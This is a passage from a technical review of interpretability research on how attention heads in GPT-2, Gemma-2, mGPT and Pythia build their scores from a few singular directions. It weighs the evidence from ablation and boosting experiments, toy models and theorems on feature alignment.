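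A language model wrote the descriptions, and they cover only one circuit per cluster, so they would be weak evidence by themselves. But Ge and colleagues had already reached a very similar account with sparse autoencoders, including the mark on the second of two linked names. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results make the account considerably more credible.

It is less clear that GPT-2 small has two separate mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues had shown that moving either way along a single direction shifts head 9.9's attention between the first and second names. Such a reversal would produce a negative similarity at the destination. But a pure reversal should also make the source similarity negative, unless shared signals, such as the one for proper nouns, offset it.

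Gemma-2 2B fitted neither pattern. Its circuits tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred, and several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues suggest that the model responds to finer details of the prompts. The names, places and objects also varied, so labelling the same clusters by these would be an easy first check. Clustering can reveal a difference that nobody planned to look for, but someone still has to think of the property that explains it.

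### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues extended the comparison to 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT. Mostly the same heads and MLPs took part in every language, as earlier work had found, but the signals differed more. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped by language but not by name order.

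Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, which suggested that related languages might share more signals. To test this, the researchers paired prompts with the same wording and name order across languages and averaged the circuit distances for each pair of languages. They then compared these averages with distances from URIEL+, a database of language properties.

| Model | Correlation with syntactic distance | Correlation with genetic distance (shared ancestry) |
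|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

These correlations are high, but each rests on only six pairs of languages, and the pairs are not independent because every language appears in three of them. English is also the only one of the four that is not a Romance language, so the correlation with ancestry would still be strong if the models simply handled English one way and the other three another way. The Spanish prompts also include an extra pronoun, "le", which complicates the comparison because small changes in wording had already been found to alter traces in Pythia. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. Adding German and Dutch would help to show whether relatedness matters or whether the models only treat English differently from the Romance languages.

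A more specific comparison uses a single bilingual prompt made up of an English sentence, in which Mary gives the speaker a book and a card, and a French translation that breaks off after "un livre et une". Gemma-2 2B predicts "carte" (card) as the next word with 99% probability, compared with about 8% without the English sentence. In the trace for "carte", heads 18.6 and 19.1 attend from "une" to the English word "card" and supply about 19% of the direct support for the answer. Neither head appears in the trace for the runner-up, "lettre" (letter). These heads are obvious candidates for the translation step, but the comparison doesn't show how far the probability of "carte" would fall without them.

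## Testing the components by removing or strengthening them

The two heads that attend to "card" in the translation example may or may not matter for the answer, and tracing alone can't settle that. The direct test is to change what a component writes while the model runs and see what happens. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

1. A contribution is part of the attention score. This follows from the algebra and needs no experiment.
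2. Removing the contribution changes the attention weight.
3. Removing the contribution changes the model's answer.

A component can supply most of a token's attention score without affecting the attention weights. In the first section's worked example, the first writer supplied most of both tokens' scores, but removing it would leave the weights unchanged. A component can also change which token a head attends to without affecting the answer, because the head may copy nothing that matters to the answer. And a component can affect the answer through an MLP while every later head attends exactly as before.

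Different tests support different claims:

| Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Delete contributions from one head's scores and recompute the softmax | Claim 2 |
| Remove a signal from the input of one later head | Claim 2 if the weight changes, claim 3 if the answer does |
| Remove a signal from the output of the component that wrote it | Claim 3, by any route through the model |
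| Scale down many directions at once and compare the predictions | Claim 3, for the whole set of directions |
| Subtract a component's output from the input of every later attention layer | Claim 3, for the whole component |

### Changing one signal in GPT-2 small

Franco and Crovella intervened on their 2024 traces of the IOI task. Each edge in a trace links an earlier head to a later one. The edge's signal is $Po$, where $o$ is the earlier head's output and $P$ is the projection onto the singular directions that the counting rule kept for the later head. Ablation subtracts this signal from the residual vector $x$, giving $x-Po$, and boosting adds it, giving $x+Po$.

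The researchers removed or strengthened components in two places. A local intervention changes only the input to one later attention head. A global intervention changes the earlier head's output, so every later component receives the altered signal. In both cases, they measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where logits are the numbers the model converts into probabilities for the next word.

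With a few exceptions, ablating an edge reduced this difference and boosting it increased the difference. Edges with larger contributions in the trace generally had larger effects. The boosting results matter because crude damage to the model could easily explain a worse answer, but not a better one. Ablating the outgoing edges of head 2.8, which was missing from Wang and colleagues' circuit, also affected performance, so its place in the trace is probably not a mistake.

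As a control, Franco and Crovella repeated the interventions with an equal number of the same head's other singular directions, chosen at random. This is stricter than using random directions in the residual stream, which would lie mostly outside the 64 dimensions the head reads. But the control doesn't match the length of the intervention vector. The selected directions have large contributions, so the real interventions probably change the head's input more than the control does. A control of equal length would separate the effect of direction from that of size.

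Local interventions changed the residual stream only slightly. The cosine similarity between the vector before and after an intervention was usually above 0.999, and the vector's length typically changed by less than 1%. A cosine similarity of 0.999 corresponds to moving the vector by about 4.5% of its length.

Franco and Crovella also plotted the attention scores for edges into two of the name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, and the scores fell in every case. For edges that reach 10.0 through the token "Mary", local ablations reduced the model's preference for "Mary" in proportion to the fall in the score. Global ablations generally did not, as one would expect if they also affect the answer by other routes.

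This is good evidence for the third claim and slightly weaker evidence for the second. A lower score doesn't guarantee a lower weight, since an ablation at the destination token changes the query and can lower competing tokens' scores too. At the source token, the local intervention as defined changes the head's input, which would affect both the key and the information the head copies. Some of the effect on the answer may therefore not come from a change in where the head attends.

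### Cutting several edges

The 2024 trace contains many parallel paths, and ablating more than one at a time shows how their effects combine. For example, heads 0.9 and 0.11 feed parallel paths. Globally ablating all the edges out of either head had a significant effect on the answer, and ablating both sets had a larger effect. The effects of ablating many other parallel paths were also roughly additive. The effects of ablating edges in series often were not, which makes sense because cutting the first edge leaves less for the second cut to remove.

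For heads 0.9 and 0.11, ablating the same signals locally, only at the receiving heads, had a smaller effect. Franco and Crovella attribute this to other heads being able to do the same work. For some single edges, however, the local intervention had a larger effect than the global one, presumably because components in between modified the signal after the global intervention.

### When attention falls and the answer improves

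Head 9.6 is the main exception. When Franco and Crovella locally ablated the edges into it, its attention scores fell as expected, but the model's preference for "Mary", the correct answer, increased. Larger drops in the score came with larger improvements in the answer, and boosting the same edges made the answer worse. Global ablation had the usual harmful effect.

They suggest that head 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers. Later heads may instead be reacting to the change. The negative name movers might lower the prediction of "Mary" less when 9.6 has copied less of that name. Repeating the test with the outputs of those later heads held fixed would help decide between the two explanations.

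A head can make an answer worse. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) learns an adjustable gate for each head in several Llama 3 models and sorts the heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that are irrelevant. The signals into head 9.6 did control its attention score, so the trace was right about the head. It would have been misleading only if someone assumed that more attention to "Mary" always helps.

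### Ablating ACC and ACC++ signals

The second claim needs no separate experiment for the later tracing methods, ACC and ACC++, because every set of signals they return passes their removal test by construction.

The ACC++ test is calculated for a single head, and a running model can't always reproduce it. When ACC++ removes signals from the destination token, it leaves that token's key unchanged. In the model, a token's query and key both come from the same residual vector, so removing a signal from that vector would normally change both.

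Removing or strengthening signals tests whether they affect the model's answer as well as its attention. Franco and Crovella reported in 2025 that intervening on ACC signals changed the model's performance while barely changing the residual vectors. Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment with ACC++ on IOI, where ablating or boosting its signals changed performance more than the same interventions on random signals. They describe the effect as "often" measurable, which is reasonable because ACC++ selects signals only for their effect on attention.

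The cosine similarity after these ablations was close to 0.99, which means the vector moved by about 14% of its length. That change is still fairly small, but it is roughly three times as large as the change at a cosine of 0.999. It may be larger partly because Franco and colleagues removed subsets of signals together. Cosines near 1 are hard to interpret unless you convert them to distances.

### Learning which directions to keep

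Instead of tracing edges, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, remove directions from the whole model at once. They apply SVD to every QK matrix, every output-value matrix and both weight matrices of every MLP in GPT-2 small, with the biases included. Each singular direction gets a multiplier $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which training adjusts while the model's own weights stay fixed. The loss is

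$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p\,\|\,p_{m}\,\big]+\lambda\sum_k m_k ,$$

where $p$ is the original model's prediction and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The second term pushes the multipliers towards zero.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
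| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss of performance on the last two tasks as minimal. That seems right for Gender Pronoun. On Greater-Than, an exact match of 0.33 suggests the masked model usually gives a different answer, although many years can be correct. On IOI, accuracy fell by nine points.

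The selected directions preserved the predictions much better than a random selection or the directions with the largest singular values. In the QK matrices, the multipliers were highest in heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, such as the name movers and S-inhibition heads. This agreement is useful because the training procedure had no access to the published circuit.

The result shows that a small set of directions is roughly enough for each task, but not that every direction in the set is necessary, since another set might work equally well. Because the mask covers the whole model, the figures in the table can't show how much of the lost performance comes from changes in attention.

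### Several functions in one head

Ahmad and colleagues then looked closely at head 9.6 and found different patterns in three of its QK directions:

- Direction 1 responds to the first token in the text, with values 20 to 25 times larger than for later tokens.
- Direction 7 separates names from actions. Names averaged +3.52 and actions averaged −4.44. In one sentence, "Jerry" and "Mary" had values of about +2.8, while "went" and "gave" were below −4.
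- Direction 28 responds to names, and often more strongly to a first mention than to a later one. In one example, "Kevin" fell from 5.22 to 2.07.

They conclude that the head performs several independent computations. The three directions are independent in that they are at right angles to each other, but two of them distinguish names from other words, so their functions overlap. The first-token direction is more clearly separate and also appears in other heads, including 10.0.

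These descriptions come from measuring the directions on different tokens, not from removing them one at a time, so they mostly support the first claim, that the directions contribute to the score in recognisable ways. Ahmad and colleagues say the causal role of each direction is still unclear. If 9.6 has several functions, one of them might explain why weakening its inputs improved the answer in Franco and Crovella's experiment, but neither study tested this.

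### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Ablating every component of a large model takes a lot of computation, so it would help to predict the effects from a normal run. Chen and colleagues tested whether UNPACK's interaction scores can do this. If component $k$ writes $c_{ks}$ at source token $s$, its interaction score with a later head whose destination vector is $x$ is

$$\operatorname{std}_s\!\left(\frac{x^\top\Omega\,c_{ks}}{\sqrt r}\right),$$

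the standard deviation of its contributions across source tokens. A component that adds the same amount to every token's score gets zero, as it should. For a later MLP, the interaction score is the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs.

Chen and colleagues summed these scores over later components and positions on 1,000 sentences from The Pile. They then subtracted a component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and measured the rise in perplexity on 200 other sentences. The table shows the average rank correlation within a layer, which is 1 when the interaction scores and the ablation effects rank the components identically.

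| Pythia model | Components ablated | Correlation, attention | Correlation, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correlations are strong over a fortyfold range of model size. But each layer contributed only five components, which Chen and colleagues chose to cover the range of interaction scores, and ordering five widely spaced components is easier than ordering all of them. The attention ablation also removes the component from the information that later heads copy, while the interaction score measures only its effect on their keys. So the results show that a simple measurement predicts which components matter to later attention layers, but they don't show that the damage comes from changes in where those layers attend.

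They tested the credit that UNPACK assigns to input tokens in a similar way. On 300 sentences in GPT-2 small, they zeroed the token embeddings one after another, starting with either the most or the least credited tokens. Averaged over the zeroing steps, the probability of the original prediction was 0.085 higher when the least credited tokens were zeroed first. A random ranking gave a difference of −0.001, and the best of the three existing methods they tried gave 0.084, essentially the same as UNPACK.

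### Components that matter on every prompt

UNPACK's credit differs most from the published IOI circuit in layer 0, where the heads get a lot of credit but most aren't in the circuit. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared 100 IOI prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats.

Duplicate-token head 3.0's share of the credit passed to the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, and induction head 5.5's share fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. Head 0.11's share stayed about the same, at 13.9% and 14.4%. Chen and colleagues compare layer-0 heads to a bias term because these heads contribute to every prompt, whether or not the model has to do the task.

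They can still be important. Head 0.11 is one of the two heads whose outgoing edges significantly affected the answer when Franco and Crovella ablated them. The results seem to conflict because the two methods use different baselines. Wang and colleagues used patching, which misses a head that writes nearly the same thing on both prompts. Ablation removes everything the head wrote, including anything the model needs on every prompt. Patching is therefore better for finding what is specific to a task, while ablation is better for finding everything the answer depends on.

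### Later heads can compensate

The most familiar objection to ablation is self-repair, where later components make up for a removed one. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small do this. If removing a component barely changes the model's answer, the component may have done little, or later components may have made up for its removal.

Franco and Crovella point out that tracing from a single run avoids self-repair, because nothing in the model has changed. This applies to the traces but not to the ablations they use to validate them. Self-repair is a problem mainly for the third claim. A local ablation still tests the second claim properly, because it changes the head's attention before any later component can react.

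For the third claim, it helps to remove parallel routes together, as the results for 0.9 and 0.11 show. Another option is to freeze the other heads' attention patterns. When Kamath and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to steer fewer than half as many heads.

### A patch can open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching a subspace can change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, which the model does not use on normal text. The subspace then appears to carry information that it doesn't.

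Patching along a direction can mislead, as an invented example with two coordinates shows. The first coordinate is 1 when a name comes first and −1 when it comes second, but no later component reads it. The second coordinate is always 0, but later components would respond strongly if it changed. Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), copying that part of the vector from (−1, 0) into (1, 0). The result is (0, −1), and because the second coordinate has changed, the model's answer may change too. The researcher might then conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent the name's position, but the model never used either coordinate for that purpose.

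Ablation has the same weakness. Removing the diagonal part of (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the second coordinate.

Singular directions provide some protection against ablating parts of a vector that the head doesn't read. For example, a head that reads only the second coordinate has (0, 1) as its singular direction. The vector (1, 0) has no component along that direction, so ablating the signal correctly has no effect. More generally, the head reads every direction with a nonzero singular value, so a part it doesn't read can't enter the signal.

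The protection applies only to the head whose matrix supplied the directions. A global intervention also changes the vector that other components read, and for them the same direction may mix parts they use with parts they don't use. Local interventions are therefore less open to this objection. However, a local intervention can still remove a signal that the head reads but that is the same in every prompt. Removing it would change the attention even though the signal carried no information about the text.

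### Activations outside their normal range

Deleting a component can also put the model in a state it never reaches on real text, so a bad answer may reflect that unusual state rather than the lost information.

The choice of ablation method can change whether a head appears to strengthen or weaken a feature. The LessWrong post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a small experiment on Gemma-2 2B with a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to repeated text. Setting the output of one head in layer 12 to zero reduced the feature by 57%, but setting it to its average increased the feature by 7%. The contrast appeared with all three autoencoders that the author trained, though the percentages come from a single run. The post also cites Li and Janson (2024), who found that common ablation methods gave effects on IOI that differed by a factor of 3 to 10.

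The objection applies to Franco and Crovella's ablations because they set a signal to zero. The high cosine similarities partly answer it, since they show that the residual vector as a whole hardly changes. But a head depends on only some directions in that vector. Suppose the vector has a length of 100 and a component of 5 along the direction that matters to a head. Removing a signal of 4 along that direction leaves only a fifth of the component, yet the cosine similarity between the original and altered vectors is still 0.9992. It would be more relevant to check whether the remaining value falls within the range the head receives on ordinary prompts.

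Ahmad and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by replacing what they removed with activations from a similar prompt that has a different answer. They did this for the MLPs and for the information that heads move. For the QK matrices, which determine the attention scores, they removed directions without replacing them, because they thought mixing tokens from two prompts in one softmax could produce misleading scores.

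Strengthening a signal can also push it outside its normal range. In the Gender Pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues reversed nearly all of the model's choices between "he" and "she" by giving certain output directions their average value for the opposite gender, but only when they also multiplied the strength of those directions, in one test by 20. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them at their normal strength. Franco and Crovella's boosting only doubles a signal, which makes it a more realistic test.

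## Toy models and theorems on why scores decompose sparsely

Theory offers some possible reasons why training would concentrate a head's attention score in a few singular directions instead of spreading it over all 64. Interventions can show that those directions matter to the head, but they don't explain the concentration. The most direct evidence comes from a small artificial model, in which researchers can compare singular directions with the true features, and from theorems about idealised versions of that model.

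Franco and Crovella gave the simplest argument in 2024, as a lemma. Take a destination vector $x$ and a source vector $y$. Among all rank-one matrices $D$ with a Frobenius norm of 1, the one that gives the highest score $x^\top D y$ is

$$D=\frac{x\,y^\top}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

This follows because any such matrix has the form $ab^\top$ with unit vectors $a$ and $b$, so the score is $(x\cdot a)(b\cdot y)$, which is highest when $a$ points along $x$ and $b$ along $y$. The same matrix gives the highest score among matrices of any rank with the same norm, because $x^\top D y$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $D$ and $xy^\top$, and that sum is largest when $D$ is proportional to $xy^\top$. A head whose matrix has limited norm therefore raises the score of one pair $(x, y)$ the most by using a single pair of directions.

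Franco and Crovella suggested that training may do this for each pair of vectors a head needs to match. If the vectors were all perpendicular, each pair could have its own singular directions, but if they were only nearly perpendicular, each vector would more likely extend along a few of them.

The lemma does not account for competition between tokens. To score $y$ well above another token $y'$, a head needs a large $x^\top D(y-y')$, and the best source-side direction is then $y-y'$. To attend to "Mary" over "John", a head should read what distinguishes the two names, which may be a small part of either vector.

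### A model with known features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella built a toy model that learns its features and its attention weights together. The basic version has 20 features in a 10-dimensional residual stream. Each feature is present in a token with a fixed probability and has a random strength between 0 and 1. The token's vector is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its strength.

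The model has two jobs. It must recover every feature's strength from the token's vector, which gives a reconstruction loss. Its single attention head must also match target attention weights, which the researchers get by applying softmax to target scores

$$\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,a_i\,b_j ,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature strengths in the destination and source tokens. Setting $T_{01}=1$ and every other entry to zero tells the head to attend when feature 0 is at the destination and feature 1 is at the source. The total loss is the reconstruction loss plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the attention loss.

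Without the attention head, the 20 features form ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. The two features in a pair interfere little with each other because the reconstruction step uses a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

When the toy model includes the head and a single pair of interest, the QK matrix ends up with one large singular value. The corresponding query-side direction lies along feature 0, and the key-side direction lies along feature 1. Both features also become perpendicular to the other 18, which share eight dimensions.

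The researchers attribute this rearrangement to the reconstruction loss, but the attention targets probably contribute too. A head has no ReLU, so keeping an opposite for feature 0 would lower the scores of tokens with feature 1, which the target doesn't allow. Meeting the target exactly requires a direction that responds to feature 0 and is perpendicular to the other 19 features, so those 19 must fit into nine dimensions. The reconstruction loss then favours making feature 0 perpendicular to all of them.

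A larger version has 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, whose targets fall from 26 to 7. All 40 features of interest align with singular vectors, and the singular values are in the same order as the targets.

The unequal targets matter here because equal targets would give the pairs equal singular values, leaving the individual directions undetermined. A head could then store each feature in its own direction while the computed singular vectors mixed the features. Real heads with several equally important features could have this problem.

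The researchers varied the other settings using four pairs with targets of 24, 21, 18 and 15. Alignment held for 10 to 30 features, for heads with 4 to 10 dimensions, for different numbers of source tokens and for values of $\lambda$ spanning two orders of magnitude. It failed only when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, which made the target pairs rare in training. At the default setting, a token contains about ten features at once, so the head never receives them separately.

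### The order of learning

In a run with four pairs, the singular vectors and features moved in turn. Feature 0, from the pair with the highest target, barely moved, and the first query-side singular vector reached it around step 1,500. The second singular vector kept moving until about step 4,000. Feature 1 then shifted abruptly towards a position perpendicular to feature 0. The remaining pairs followed the same pattern, and all eight features were aligned by step 10,000.

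This order is probably related to how training changes a product of two matrices. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, show that if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ start out balanced in size, training them separately changes $\Omega$ as if its learning rate grew with $\Omega$ itself. Under the same assumption, the singular value of a direction pair grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so small differences become large. If two pairs start with singular values of 0.01 and the training data push the first twice as hard, the second is still at 0.1 when the first reaches 1.

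*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves that simplified transformers with small initial weights learn in stages. The loss stays on a plateau for most of each stage, then drops as the rank of the weights rises by at most one. In experiments with vision transformers that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, the rank of the change in the weights also grew gradually.

In a full model, however, attention weights may start learning later than in the toy model. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), the query and key matrices stay near zero while other weights learn a rank-one structure, because the query and key matrices initially have almost no effect on the loss. The toy model avoids this delay because its head has explicit targets from the first step.

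The order may also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a spectral method that moves all the singular directions of an update at the same speed. With this method, the heads in a simplified model with linear attention learn all at once instead of one after another. The toy model was trained with AdamW. Training it with Muon would be an easy way to test whether alignment depends on learning the pairs in sequence.

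### Whitened features

Theorem 1 in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* describes the QK matrix when the features are fixed and one pair is of interest. Let $f_i$ be the destination-side feature directions and $g_j$ the source-side ones, and define

$$\Sigma_f=\sum_i f_i f_i^\top,\qquad \Sigma_g=\sum_j g_j g_j^\top .$$

These matrices record how heavily the features use each direction. If the head should respond to $f_1$ with $g_1$, the best matrix is

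$$\Omega^*=\alpha\,\big(\Sigma_f^{-1}f_1\big)\big(\Sigma_g^{-1}g_1\big)^\top ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. It has rank one, so its only singular vectors with a nonzero singular value are proportional to $\Sigma_f^{-1}f_1$ and $\Sigma_g^{-1}g_1$. The paper calls these whitened features. Multiplying by the inverse turns a vector away from directions that many features share.

A two-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose the destination features are $f_1=(1,0)$ and $f_2=(0.8,0.6)$, which overlap heavily. Then

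$$\Sigma_f=\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_f^{-1}f_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of this vector with $f_1$ is 1, and with $f_2$ it is 0, so the head detects $f_1$ without responding to $f_2$. But the singular vector, $(0.6,-0.8)$, has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with $f_1$, so a researcher who read it as the feature itself would be 53 degrees off. Multiplying the singular vector by $\Sigma_f$, a correction the paper calls anti-whitening, gives $(0.6,0)$, which points along $f_1$.

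Researchers may be able to approximate anti-whitening without a full list of features, which they lack for real models. If features occurred independently and equally often, as the theorem assumes, the covariance matrix of the token vectors would be proportional to $\Sigma_f$, so researchers could estimate $\Sigma_f$ up to scale from ordinary activations. Features in real text are neither independent nor equally common, so this would only be a rough correction.

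When the features are isotropic, meaning they use all directions equally, $\Sigma_f$ is a multiple of the identity and whitening changes only a vector's length. The theorem's corollary is that the singular vectors then match the features exactly. For example, three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another in a plane are isotropic, with $\Sigma_f=1.5I$. The detector for the first feature is two-thirds of that feature's vector. It gives 0.67 for the first feature and −0.33 for each of the others, so a head can have interference even when the alignment is exact.

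### What Theorem 1 assumes

In the informal version of Theorem 1, the target score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The proof instead uses the attention weights of a "teacher" head whose QK matrix is already $\alpha(\Sigma_f^{-1}f_1)(\Sigma_g^{-1}g_1)^\top$ as the target, and shows that a student head trained on those weights learns the same matrix.

The steps are sound. The loss is lowest only when the student's attention weights always equal the teacher's. If the weights are equal, the two heads' scores can differ only by a constant for each destination, and subtracting one source token's score from another's cancels this constant. Because the tokens vary in every direction, the two matrices must then be equal.

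None of these steps depends on whitening. If the teacher's matrix were random, the same proof would show that the student learns that random matrix. So Theorem 1 proves that only one QK matrix can produce a given pattern of attention across all inputs, and the whitening comes from the choice of teacher.

The choice is reasonable. When there are more features than dimensions, generally no matrix can give a score of 1 for one feature pair and 0 for all the others. The whitened matrix is the least-squares solution, meaning it minimises the sum of squared errors over all feature pairs. But training with softmax and cross-entropy doesn't minimise squared error, so the theorem doesn't establish that a head trained on the original targets would learn this matrix.

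The toy experiments are better evidence for alignment because their targets are set directly by which features are present, without a teacher matrix. The feature directions can also change in these experiments. Once the features of interest are perpendicular to all the others, the head can match the original targets exactly, and whitening no longer changes the directions of those features.

The theorem also covers only one pair. For several pairs, the natural extension is a sum of rank-one matrices, but the terms of such a sum are the singular direction pairs only if the detectors on each side are perpendicular. Theorem 3 addresses this. It assumes that the first pair is already aligned with the head's top singular vectors, holds $\Omega$ fixed and lets a second pair $(f_2,g_2)$ move. The objective includes a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}(g_1\cdot g_2)^2$ for overlap on the source side. At the optimum,

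$$g_1\cdot g_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\mu}\,\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra attention loss that a perpendicular arrangement would cause. If it would cause none, the optimum is exactly perpendicular.

This is almost unavoidable because the objective directly rewards perpendicular features. The theorem mainly confirms that attention training doesn't interfere when the head already has a separate direction pair available. The penalty stands in for the toy model's reconstruction loss, which language models don't have. They must keep features distinguishable for later layers, which might have a similar effect, but neither the theorem nor the toy model tests that.

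### Uneven features

Features in real models are far from isotropic. To measure this, write $\Sigma_f=\frac{N}{D}(I+E_f)$ for $N$ unit-length features in $D$ dimensions, so that $E_f$ is zero when they use all directions equally. Theorem 2 limits the angle between the singular vectors and the features by

$$\sin\theta<\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},\qquad \tau=4\lVert E_f\rVert\lVert E_g\rVert+2\lVert E_f\rVert+2\lVert E_g\rVert ,$$

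where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest singular value. If both sides have $\lVert E\rVert=0.05$, the angle is less than about 15 degrees. Above about 0.11, the bound exceeds 1 and excludes nothing.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella used sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small and found values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. Theorem 2 therefore does not apply to GPT-2, because even the smallest value is about 90 times too large.

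They used the toy model instead. They froze the features, stretched the whole set along one random direction to reach values of $\lVert E\rVert$ up to 50, and trained only the head. For each feature of interest, they recorded the highest cosine similarity with any singular vector. The mean of these similarities stayed above 0.75 even near the top of GPT-2's range.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score is the best of ten matches, and a random set of ten perpendicular directions in ten dimensions would give an average best match of about 0.61. But the test was also harsh, because at a value of 50 the stretched direction accounts for about 85% of $\Sigma_f$'s total over all directions, compared with about 7% for the most heavily used direction in GPT-2. The unevenness in GPT-2 is also unlikely to be confined to one direction, so the two cases are hard to compare.

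Anti-whitening improved the alignment considerably. This is independent evidence for the formula in Theorem 1, because the head in this experiment was trained on feature targets, without a whitened teacher.

### From alignment to a sparse score

If singular vectors align with features, sparse scores follow from the algebra. Writing both tokens as sums of features and $\Omega$ as a sum of singular direction pairs gives

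$$x^\top\Omega y=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot u_k)\;\sigma_k\;(v_k\cdot g_j)\,b_j .$$

A term is large only if feature $i$ has a large component along $u_k$ and feature $j$ has a large component along the matching $v_k$. When the features of interest align with these directions and the other features are perpendicular to them, each direction pair responds to one feature pair. If the destination has the query feature of one pair and the source has the key feature of another, they add nothing to the score. If only one complete pair is present, the score has one large term, however many pairs the head responds to.

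Early in the toy model's training, relative attention is spread over many directions even when a single feature pair of interest is present. Later, one direction supplies almost all of it, and the size of that contribution varies with the strength of the features. As measured by $S(v)$, scores are sparsest when one pair of interest is present, less sparse with two, and much less sparse with none.

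GPT-2 differs on the last point, since the heads Franco and Crovella examined used few directions even when they weren't firing. The toy experiments also give the head no pairs that should lower a score, so they can't reproduce the strong negative terms found in GPT-2. Setting some entries of $T$ below zero would be a simple extension.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because sparse scores like Pythia's could also arise if singular vectors align with directions that are merely over-represented in the residual stream. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) suggests how this might happen, describing a training task in which attention weights converge towards the direction along which the inputs vary most.

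Another difference is that the toy model gives its most important pairs the largest singular values, while the largest contributions in Pythia often come from some of the smallest. Feature strengths in the toy model never exceed 1, but some features in a real residual stream may be much longer than others, and a long feature can make a large contribution through a direction with a small singular value.

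### Rotary position encoding

With rotary encoding, the matrix between two tokens changes with their distance, so it isn't obvious which singular vectors should align. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella trained a version of the toy model with 16 positions and a 10-dimensional head. The encoding divides the head into five two-dimensional bands that rotate at different speeds, from 0.025 to 1 radian per position.

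Three feature pairs had targets that did not depend on distance, and a fourth had a target that oscillated with distance at the second band's frequency. All four pairs aligned with singular vectors of the unrotated matrix, which applies at distance zero. The model placed the fourth pair in the second band and the other three in the three slowest bands, where rotation changes scores least. Even at the maximum distance of 15 positions, a match in the slowest band keeps about 93% of its score.

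This makes the unrotated matrix more useful than one might expect for heads that match content at any distance. The positional pair was an easy case, though, because its target used exactly one of the available speeds. A head that attends to the most recent title would need to combine several bands, so its scores might be less sparse. The context was also very short, at 16 tokens, and slow bands turn much further over thousands of tokens.

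### More features than directions

A five-dimensional head cannot give each of ten feature pairs its own direction. When Franco, Loughridge and Crovella trained such a head on up to ten pairs, the pairs with the lowest targets all shared the direction pair with the smallest singular value, while each of the others had its own. The same happened with up to 20 pairs in a 10-dimensional head.

Attention scores can't distinguish pairs that share a direction. Suppose one pair links an opening bracket to a closing one and another links a title to a surname. If both use the same direction pair, a title at the destination also raises the scores of closing brackets. The score can still have a single large term, but that term can mean more than one thing.

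Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations one attention layer can store in total. The layer has to work with any selection of items from a vocabulary of $n$, and for each item it must find the ones it is related to. With $R$ relations and embeddings of width $d$, the combined key dimension of all the heads must grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{R}{d}\,\log\frac{n^2}{R}.$$

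Adler also constructs heads that come close to this limit in a simplified model that uses only the highest score from any head. The simplest construction assumes that every item has its own embedding dimension and one target. It gives each item a random key of +1s and −1s and sets its query equal to its target's key. In a 64-dimensional head, a correct match scores 64, while a typical wrong match scores around 8 or −8. The required head dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

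Such a head would have dense scores. Each of the 64 terms in a correct match is a square, so none is negative, and Franco and Crovella's counting rule would keep nearly all of them. Using one direction per relation gives sparse scores but limits a 64-dimensional head to 64 relations, while random keys allow many more relations but make the scores less sparse. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many directions, as one would expect from a head near the dense end of this trade-off.

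When embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are items, relations stored in the same head interfere. Adler shows that dividing the same total key dimension among more, smaller heads reduces this interference, even if each item has only one target. The advantage persisted in a full one-layer transformer with frozen GPT-2 embeddings. Storing a few relations in each of many heads would also make sparse scores more likely, but Adler's results concern what a layer can store, not how a trained model divides relations among its heads.

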